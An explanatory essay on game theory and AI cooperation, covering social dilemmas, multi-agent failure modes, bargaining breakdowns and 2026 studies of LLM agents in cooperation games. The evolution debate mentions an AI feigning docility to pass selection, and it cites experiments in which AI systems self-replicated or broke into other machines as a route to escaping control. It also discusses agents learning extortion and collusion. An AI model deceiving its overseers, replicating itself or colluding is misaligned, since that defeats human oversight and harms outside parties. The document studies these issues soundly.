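# Why cooperation between AI systems does not arise for free, and whether a world of many AI developers needs enforced rules

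## What does it mean to say that cooperation is not free?

Artificial intelligence systems increasingly act on people's behalf. An LLM agent is a large language model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as haggling over a purchase or trading on a market. As people use more of these agents, the agents deal with one another more often. The companies and states that build AI systems also deal with one another, mostly as rivals. In both settings, all the parties might do better if each held back a little, but each might do better still if only the others held back. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked on this problem since about 1950.

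Two claims about AI rest on their work. The first is that AI systems will not cooperate, or limit their own power, unless someone designs them or their surroundings to make them do so. The second is that the world cannot safely reach very advanced AI through goodwill alone while many developers compete to build it. People often make these claims together, but most of the evidence for one does not support the other.

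### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to an experiment in early 1950, in which the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

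*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents on a version of this game in which a party that cooperates gives up 1 unit and the other party receives 2. Suppose that A and B each start with 1 unit and choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. To defect is to serve oneself at the expense of the group, which here means keeping the unit. The table shows A's result first and B's second.

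| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets one unit more by defecting in either case, so it does not need to guess what B will do. Game theorists call defecting a dominant strategy here because it gives A the best result whatever B does. B faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

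Neither party has made a mistake, and a cleverer party would do the same. Talking beforehand does not help much either, because a promise to cooperate does not change any of the numbers in the table.

Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone switches to cooperating, A drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either party can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium is therefore stable but may still be bad for everyone in it.

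A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. It can involve any number of parties. In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues also use, everyone gets 1.5 if all three contribute to a common pot and 1 if nobody does, but a player who contributes nothing while the other two contribute gets 2.

Cooperation is "not free" in two senses. The cooperator gives something up, and someone has to supply a reason for doing so, because the situation itself contains none. A cooperation mechanism is a change to the situation, such as repeated dealings or a binding contract, that can give even self-interested parties a reason to cooperate.

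The dilemma exists only where the parties' goals differ. If A gave B's units the same weight as its own, it would value mutual cooperation at 4 and exploiting B at 3. If B defected, A would value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2, so cooperating would be A's better choice whatever B did. Whether AI agents face the dilemma therefore depends on whose goals they pursue.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

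The field of cooperative AI studies these problems where AI is involved. Its founding statement, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), defines the aim as helping individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper argues that machine learning researchers had put too much effort into games such as chess and go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Such situations are rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for the field, according to a summary of the same name by GovAI, the governance research centre where Dafoe worked.

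*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the taxonomy that most later work starts from. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone outside the group wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail because their actions do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two language models acting as drivers. They trained one to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other to pull over to the left, a convention they took from India. Although each drove competently by its own rules, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The models were old and weak (GPT-3.5), and Hammond and colleagues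 think it is reasonable to expect that better communication will remove many such failures, except where agents have no time or channel to communicate.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with different goals that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes war and the outcome in the lower right cell of the table above. One of their examples is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little flexibility, but if everybody's assistant did the same, nobody could book a table.

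Collusion is cooperation that harms people outside the group or breaks the rules set for it. Two shops that keep their prices high together are cooperating in the sense of the table, but their customers pay more, so the public would prefer that they didn't cooperate. This complicates any plan to make AI systems more cooperative in general, because the same ability may also help them reach agreements the public doesn't want.

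Greater capability helps less with conflict and collusion than with miscoordination. Conflict and collusion arise because agents pursue goals that differ from what others want, and Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents may make the results worse.

### Why loyal agents do not remove the dilemma

Most AI safety research concerns alignment, which in its narrow sense means getting an AI system to act according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem, with one clear principal at the top. Their own field centres on "horizontal" problems, in which there are several principals and the preferences of each should count. Solving the vertical problem can leave the horizontal ones unsolved because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) puts it, people have different and often conflicting goals.

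Haggling is an everyday example. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent running on its Claude models, and let the agents buy and sell the employees' belongings for a week without human intervention. In one sale described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a folding bicycle in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. In a parallel run with the same buyer and seller, but with a weaker model acting for the seller, the bicycle sold for $38. Both agents were doing their job, and the buyer paid more when the seller's agent did its job better.

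The two agents still reached a deal, as agents in that market usually did. They struck 186 deals in all, and people who rated the deals found them fair on average. But the owners were colleagues trading spare possessions, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. In harder bargaining, neither side knows the least the other would accept. An agent that asks for more gets a better price if the other side gives in and no deal if it does not, so two agents can each make a sensible demand and still miss a trade that would have benefited both owners. The seller of a sound used car has a related problem because the buyer cannot simply take the seller's word for its condition. Hammond and colleagues trace such breakdowns to the parties' incentives and see no reason to assume that general progress in AI will fix them.

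Haggling resembles a prisoner's dilemma only loosely, but *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example that fits exactly, and in which nobody is selfish. Two charitable funds, which AI systems might manage, each have $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. The first fund values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and the second feels the same about Town 2. The totals below assume that neither cares about the other's town. If both give to the climate, each fund counts 40,000 units, because it also values the other's gift. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one gives to the climate while the other cleans its streets, the first counts 20,000 and the second 50,000. Dividing these totals by 10,000 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs in the table above. Each fund counts more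 units by cleaning its own streets whatever the other does, so an AI manager perfectly loyal to its fund would clean the streets.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which cooperation fails even though both agents have almost the same goal. Two agents each supply one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's score is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality part (2 each if they tie). If both choose 7, each scores 9. But an agent that drops to 6 scores 10, after which the other does better by going to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each scores 2. With a finer scale of quality, the same decline happens even if the bonus is arbitrarily small relative to the common goal. The example is constructed and doesn't show how often real systems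 face such a situation, but it does show that nearly aligned agents don't always produce a nearly good outcome.

One could instead train agents to care about everyone's results, which removes the dilemma, as shown above. Tewolde and colleagues see a drawback in relying on well-meaning users and developers to choose this. An owner whose agent makes concessions to strangers may well prefer a different agent.

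### Agents and developers

The parties in the table can be LLM agents, or the companies and states that build them. The AI Safety Book's *Cooperation* chapter treats cooperation among AI systems and cooperation among those with a stake in AI as separate needs. The distinction is useful because the owner of an online marketplace can set rules for every agent that trades there, and a researcher can run the same encounter thousands of times with known payoffs, but nobody can do either with the governments of rival powers. Their payoffs are also uncertain, since they depend on how each government weighs winning against the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. It is an open question whether the race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma at all. Success at either level also doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, agents could bargain smoothly on behalf of companies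 that are racing recklessly.

The second claim concerns a multipolar world. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over. Such scenarios feature in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A multipolar transition is then one in which several competing developers or states acquire very capable AI and none of them dominates.

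### What makes a rule an enforced one

A rule is enforced when something other than the goodwill of the party bound by it prevents breaches, as a lock does, or detects and penalises them, as a fine does. If every defection in the table carries a fine of 1.5 units, a player facing a cooperator gets 1.5 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets minus 0.5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is then dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 has this effect, because without a fine a player gains 1 by defecting.

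That assumes the enforcer catches every breach. If it catches only half, the fine has to exceed 2 to have the same effect on a party that decides by its average payoff, and if it catches none, no fine is large enough. Enforcement therefore depends on verification, which means checking from outside whether a party keeps to a rule. Even the first step of verification is unsettled for AI agents, since the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* lists ways to identify an agent and trace what it has done among the things still to be built.

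People outside government can enforce rules too. In its course on *Cooperative Infrastructure*, the Foundation teaches that social norms also always rely on enforcement, usually by many people, as when members of a group refuse to deal with someone who has cheated another member. A company's public pledge to be careful is a rule without enforcement if no one checks whether the company keeps it and there is no penalty for breaking it.

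With these terms defined, both claims can be tested. The first, that cooperation does not arise for free, would be seriously weakened if AI agents kept cooperating in social dilemmas where nothing rewarded them for it, even when their owners would gain from a more selfish agent, or if powerful systems limited themselves without anyone having arranged it. The second claim, that a multipolar transition cannot stay safe without enforced rules, does not follow from the first. Even if cooperation needs some mechanism, it may not need an enforced rule, since rivals who expect to meet again, or who fear the same accident, might restrain themselves out of self-interest. The second claim therefore needs evidence that developers and states would not do this.

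## Why can capable AI systems fail to cooperate, and when do they learn to?

AI systems acquire their behaviour in training and rarely work out their moves from a payoff table. Developers and customers then decide which systems to copy. Either training or copying can produce defection that nobody intended. Agents that reason carefully about their interests can also fail to cooperate, because two rational parties sometimes miss a bargain that both would prefer to a fight. But self-interested agents do learn to cooperate under some training conditions, and in 2026 researchers at Google described a fairly simple set of them.

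### Learning to defect

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error: the agent tries actions, and the training program makes those that bring more reward more likely. Suppose that A and B learn separately by playing the prisoner's dilemma from the table above, in which cooperating costs a player 1 unit and gives the other player 2. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's average result is

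1 − p + 2q.

Because defecting is dominant, A's training lowers p and B's training lowers q. If both start at 0.9, each agent gets 1.9 on average. When both drop to 0.8, each agent gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.2 from the other's, so its average falls to 1.8. A's training program can adjust only p, so it treats the loss as a change in A's surroundings and keeps lowering p. Eventually neither agent cooperates, and each gets 1 unit.

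An agent can gain by cooperating when the game is repeated. Suppose A's cooperation raises the probability that B cooperates in the next round by r. A loses 1 unit by cooperating but gains an average of 2r units in the next round, so A benefits overall if r is above one half. But untrained agents act more or less at random, so r is near zero, and both can learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

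Agents that each pursue their own reward often end up defecting against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites Claus and Boutilier (1998) and Foerster and colleagues (2018) for this finding. It adds that standard algorithms assume a stable environment, but a partner that is also learning keeps changing.

Later methods made agents account for their partner's learning. In one group, which includes Foerster and colleagues' method, an agent calculates how its moves will change what its partner learns. This requires an assumption about the partner's learning rule, which doesn't hold if the partner is making the same calculation. In the other group, a slow learner observes many updates of a fast, naive one, so a designer has to assign the two roles. Both kinds of method can produce cooperation, but only if designers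 build in mechanisms for that purpose.

### Selection, and the argument that competition favours selfish AI

Agents that never learn anything can still become less cooperative as a population, if people keep copying the ones that earn most. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory, describes this. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play the game in the table. A cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 1 + 2x. The share of cooperators changes at the rate

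dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average − defectors' average) = −x(1 − x).

A defector's payoff is always exactly 1 unit higher than a cooperator's, however many cooperators remain, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each unit of time. A population that starts with 90% cooperators, a ratio of 9 to 1, develops as follows.

| Time | Share of cooperators | Average result per agent |
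|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.90 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.77 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 31% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 14% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.06 |

At time 5 a defector earns about 1.1, less than the 1.8 a cooperator earned at the start. Selection has favoured defectors because they earn more than their neighbours, but everyone now earns less.

This result depends largely on random pairing. If a share r of all meetings were between agents of the same type and the rest were random, cooperators would be ahead by 2r − 1, so they would spread if r were above one half. This is the same threshold as for a partner that reciprocates.

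In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will select for selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and multiply better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks holds that AI systems meet all three because developers build many different systems, customers adopt some more than others, and new versions build on successful old ones. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out these conditions before criticising the argument Hendrycks builds on them.

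He adds two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances. The second is that competition between companies and between armies may be strong enough to weaken developers' safety measures. He compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and firms under pressure will choose it.

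Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not, and he is mainly concerned with harm to humans. He thinks it is reasonable to expect AIs to reciprocate with each other because they will have something to offer one another, while humans will have little to offer a far more capable AI. He therefore gives more reason to expect AIs to work against people than to be unable to work together.

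The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but for many breeds, people chose the meek and obedient dogs to reproduce, so aggressive dogs left fewer descendants. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Today's AI systems fit this definition because people decide which ones to develop and release. They concede that domesticated does not mean safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could similarly select AI systems for aggression.

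One objection is that a clever AI could feign docility to pass selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to feign docility is already selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Their point about evolution holds up against this objection, but as they acknowledge, that is little reassurance about safety, because a deceptive AI would be dangerous wherever its motives came from.

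The replicator equation can represent a breeder, meaning whoever chooses which agents to copy. If the breeder deducts 2 units for each defection, cooperators are 1 unit ahead, and their share rises from 6% back to 90% in the same 5 units of time. But this breeder cares about the whole population. If each owner instead copies the agent that earned that owner the most, the cooperators' share still falls exactly as in the table, even though humans control all the reproduction. Domestication is therefore a good reply to the fear that AIs will evolve to turn on their owners. It is a much weaker reply when an agent's selfishness harms other people's agents, because its owner may like the results.

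The dispute continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. Boudry replied that we are further from the ecosystem scenario than they suggest. In their *Reply to Boudry*, the three argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other machines to copy themselves. They argue that this ability gives AI systems a way to escape human control, but do not claim that evolution produced it.

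Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without knowing genetics. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Friederich had already agreed in their paper that AIs competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how close that situation is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators will struggle to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until it has measurable thresholds.

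### Bargains that fail between rational parties

Even agents that can negotiate may fail to strike a deal that would free them from these traps. War is a puzzling example, because it destroys things the two sides could have divided between them. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when agents that maximise their average payoff would end up with an outcome worse for all of them than an available alternative. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 work on wars between states, they find three main causes: private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and failure to coordinate on one of several possible deals.

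Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each believes it has a 0.7 chance of winning, so each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a fight and refuses any offer below 60. No split of 100 can give both of them 60, so they fight. But their true chances of winning must add up to 1, so their expected gains from fighting add up to only 80. If they are evenly matched, each gets 40 on average, whereas an equal split would have given each of them 50.

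With these costs, a peaceful split exists only if the two estimates add up to 1.2 or less. If fighting cost each side 20, both would settle for 50, so an equal split would just be possible. More destructive weapons can therefore make a deal easier to reach, although they also increase the damage if the two sides fail to reach one.

At least one party in this example is too optimistic. If two rational agents had started from the same assumptions, learning of the other's estimate would give each a reason to revise its own. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests why AI systems might not share assumptions. An agent's priors, the beliefs it holds before it sees the evidence, could depend on the random numbers used to start its training or on the partners it happened to train with. There is no rule for deciding which reasonable set of priors is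 correct.

Conflict can also occur when nobody is mistaken. In a version of the example with the same prize and costs, B is either strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and only B knows which. A strong B will accept nothing below 60, while a weak B will accept 20. If A makes a single final offer of 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak but has to fight when B is strong, which leaves A with 20 on average. If A correctly believes there is a one in four chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 65 to A on average, compared with 40 for the high offer. A therefore offers 20, and they fight in one case out of four.

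B cannot convince A that it is strong by saying so, because a weak B would say the same. It could let A inspect its forces, but DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a situation in which a strong country refuses inspection. The country has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival would not guess which one and launch a surprise attack, since it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. But inspectors sent to assess the army would also discover the weak point, so the country keeps them out and the war takes place.

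Two sides with full information may still fight if they cannot make binding promises. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Both know that A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 next year. If they fight now, A expects 60 and B expects 20, so B would gladly promise A 60 for good and keep 40. But next year A could expect only 20 from a fight, and B would have no reason to leave it more than that, so A attacks now. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to conflict between humans and AI, and argues that power shifts would make credible bargains hard to strike.

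Parties with good information and reliable contracts may still disagree about which deal to sign. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and A offers B 45. B would expect only 40 from fighting, but it has committed to refusing less than half to avoid being exploited, so they fight. According to an article from the Center on Long-Term Risk, such clashes should be more likely between systems that different developers built independently, since each system has learned to deal with partners like those in its own training. As a partial parallel among humans, the article cites experiments in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The average offer was usually 42–48% among Western students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

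### Would very intelligent AIs avoid costly conflict?

Some people reply that these are human limitations. A superintelligent AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it, so that nothing relevant remained hidden. Two rivals could also jointly build a successor whose only goal was to carry out their treaty. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the idea a mathematical basis. In their model, an agent can reveal its information on condition that the other has committed to a particular agreement, so the country with the weak point could admit inspectors without fear of an attack. They prove that any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided that each party gets at least the payoff the others could limit it to by punishing it. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off.

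The theorem requires agents to make disclosures that cannot be faked and commitments that cannot be broken. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that these abilities were out of reach for existing systems. An agent that receives a "copy" of its rival also needs a way to check that the copy is genuine. Clifton and colleagues add that AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or read another system's inner workings. In the meantime, they might be little better than humans at making peace. Even AIs that could become more transparent might hesitate, because a rival could pull ahead while they did the work. Some facts may stay hidden at any level of ability, for instance if the only way to learn how hard a vast and complex civilisation would fight is to run a computationally demanding simulation of it.

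Agents that get better at making commitments still have to settle which deal to commit to. Each may bind itself to a demand before it knows what the other has done, and if the demands clash, more reliable commitments make it harder to back down. Clifton and colleagues suggest layered commitments as a partial remedy, in which both sides move to a procedure agreed for that case if their first demands prove incompatible. They also warn that partial progress could do harm, because an agent may make more threats when its threats are more believable.

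The reply also assumes that AIs dislike conflict. Clifton and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to see no downside at all in fighting, but milder forms of spite could emerge in training. If a developer keeps the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. Such an agent minds the damage of a fight less, so it prefers fewer deals to fighting.

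There is little direct evidence on any of this. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate reached agreement with humans less often than a model that imitated human negotiators. This shows that training an agent to get better deals can lead to fewer agreements, but the agent was primitive by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The optimistic reply is more convincing for mature AIs that have had time to build ways of inspecting and binding one another than for new systems built in a hurry early in a close race. No one has a reliable estimate of how often bargaining would break down at either stage.

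### How extortion can turn into cooperation

The experiment by Weis and colleagues is the best evidence that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate without special mechanisms. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the same partner. The payoffs were those in the table minus 1, so each agent scored 1 per round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. Each agent was a small sequence model, a neural network that takes the game's history as input and produces the next move. Large language models are also sequence models, but much larger.

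A learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple fixed players. Each fixed player had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves alone. Its reward depended only on its own payoff.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely if it did better than expected. The second, which they designed, trains a network to predict moves and rewards. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that turn out well in the simulation. The network was first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed players, then in 30 phases of 20,000 new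 games each. With both methods, agents trained on the mixed set of partners learned to cooperate with one another, on average over 10 runs from different random starting points.

Two ablations each removed one ingredient. In one, the agents trained only with another learner, not with the fixed players. In the other, they trained with the full mix but knew from the start of each game who their partner was, including the exact probabilities if it was a fixed player. In both cases, the agents fell into mutual defection.

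To explain the difference, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against fixed players. Because these players varied so much, the agent learned to study its partner during the game and switch to whatever worked best against it. This is in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour changes within a game although its network stays the same.

An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. For example, an extortioner might cooperate with probability 0.8 if its partner has just cooperated, and never if its partner has just defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 unit for an 80% chance of receiving 2 in the next round, an expected gain of 1.6. The partner therefore does best to cooperate every time. It accepts a net gain of 0.6 per round while the extortioner gets 1.2, because it would get nothing by always defecting.

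Weis and colleagues next froze their adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent did learn to extort. When trained with A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from full mutual cooperation. Under these payoffs, the victim could then earn at most 0.5. The extortioner trained with the other method earned about 0.9, which was still more than its victim earned.

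Finally, they set two extortioners against each other. Each now faced a partner that rewarded cooperation and punished defection, so within a game each drew the other towards cooperating. Training then reinforced the behaviour that had scored well, and the pair became more cooperative from one game to the next. Varied partners had taught the agents to respond to each other, which raised r in the earlier sum above one half. The ablations removed the reason to learn this, because an agent that already knows its partner's strategy has no need to watch its moves, and a partner that does not react to an agent's moves will not cooperate more because the agent does.

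The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into defection, depending on the random starting point. This did not happen in the full mixed training. The study also covers only one two-player game and very small networks. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work for large language models, which adapt in context and learn from very varied material, but did not test any.

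The result counts against the strong view that developers must build cooperation into an AI's goals, since nothing in these agents' reward favoured it. But the researchers did supply the conditions: long games with the same partner, a varied set of training partners, and uncertainty about who the partner was. When agents meet a stranger once in an online market, there is no later round in which the stranger could return their cooperation. A developer that trains its agent against a single other learner removes the variety of partners, as one of the ablations did.

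The agents also cooperated selectively. Partway through training, once an agent had identified its opponent as a fixed player that did not return cooperation, it mostly defected for the rest of the game. It had learned to cooperate with partners that could make cooperation worthwhile and to exploit the others.

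## Do today's AI agents cooperate when nothing makes them?

Game theory predicts that self-interested agents will defect when they meet once and nothing rewards cooperation, but LLM agents may not be self-interested. In 2026, several research groups tested LLM agents in dilemmas without adding a contract, penalty or reward. The results ranged from almost no cooperation to almost complete cooperation, and much of the difference came from the goals the researchers gave the agents.

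### Agents told to score points

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that does not. The models met in every pairing, three times each, in four dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player common pot described earlier. In the third, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gains $2 and the other loses $2, so each has an incentive to undercut the other until both name $2. In the fourth, one player decides whether to trust a second player, who earns more by betraying that trust.

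The average result was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though it contributed to the common pot only about one time in five. It scored minus 0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, because the other models defected when it cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users switch to whichever model earns more. GPT-4o disappeared and the average fell to 0.02.

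The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own points. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the way to do that is to defect, so the experiment tests whether the models can work this out more than whether they are inclined to cooperate. GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant move and then chose at random to stay unpredictable, so its cooperation was not particularly idealistic.

The result shows that training had not given the newer models a cooperative habit strong enough to override a selfish instruction. Hardly any of their written reasoning mentioned trust or the common good. An owner who asks for a ruthless agent can therefore expect to get one, unless something like a binding contract changes the payoffs. Such a contract raised the score to 0.80 in the same study. But the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent behaves when its owner gives it a task without saying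 how to treat others.

### The same dilemmas told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) described the stakes in words and did not tell the models to maximise a score. The researchers took risks from an MIT repository, had GPT-5.1 turn them into scenarios structured like well-known games, and discarded the scenarios that did not fit. Of the 1,535 that remained, 490 were prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Each of 15 models played both sides, making each side's decision separately.

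The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of all scenarios. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 77% in games of chicken, where both sides get their worst outcome if neither gives way. Some failures had little to do with selfishness. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they take a risk together, but each can choose a safer, less valuable option. The models took the risk together in only 57% of those scenarios.

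Cooperation rates differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Five of the models were also in Tewolde and colleagues' study. Two of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, had nearly always defected when playing for points, but cooperated in 75% and 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas told as stories. Of the other three, GPT-4o cooperated in 79%, Gemini 3 Flash in 18% and Qwen3-30B in 13%.

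The two studies differ in several ways, so Cobben and colleagues also varied only the presentation. When they added the numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91% of the time.

Instructions about attitude have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that four models produced for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategies written with a neutral attitude cooperated with one another 88% to 100% of the time. With an aggressive attitude, the rate fell below 10% for three of the models and to 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

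Claude Opus 4.5's 98% result is the best evidence here against the claim that AI systems will not cooperate for free, because nothing in the scenarios rewarded it for cooperating. But its developer may have trained it to care about socially best outcomes, in which case its cooperation was designed, and the experiment can't show whether that happened. Opus was also playing against itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of socially best outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

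### Cooperation as a habit

An agent may cooperate without considering whether cooperation does any good. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game that psychologists and economists use to study climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and cannot get them back. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

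If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) units on average. If everyone pays an equal share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. The two outcomes are equal at a risk of p = 0.5. At a risk of 0.1, the group does better by paying nothing (36 units each against 20), and at 0.9 it does better by reaching the target (20 against 4). At high risk, even a selfish player has reason to pay 20 if the other five each pay exactly 20, because the group would otherwise miss the target. Everyone paying 20 is then a Nash equilibrium, unlike mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

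Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. In games among copies of one model, all but Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Grok contributed far more, often after the pool had already reached its target. Human groups in the original experiment responded strongly to the risk. Half of them reached the target when the risk was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1.

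All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the five, also paid when the risk was zero. A payment then protects nobody and goes to nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain it. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's average payment at zero risk dropped to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, but Grok still paid 37. Three of the models mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but this made almost no difference to what they paid.

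A fixed habit can work well among copies of the same model but fail in a group that includes another model. Gemini's agents contributed 2 units in almost every round, which is just enough for a group of six to reach the target of 120. Qwen's agents usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

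The effect of copying successful agents depended on the size of the population. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen, because the player that contributes least in any group earns the most. At a risk of 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Competition therefore does not always favour the model that contributes least, even without an added rule.

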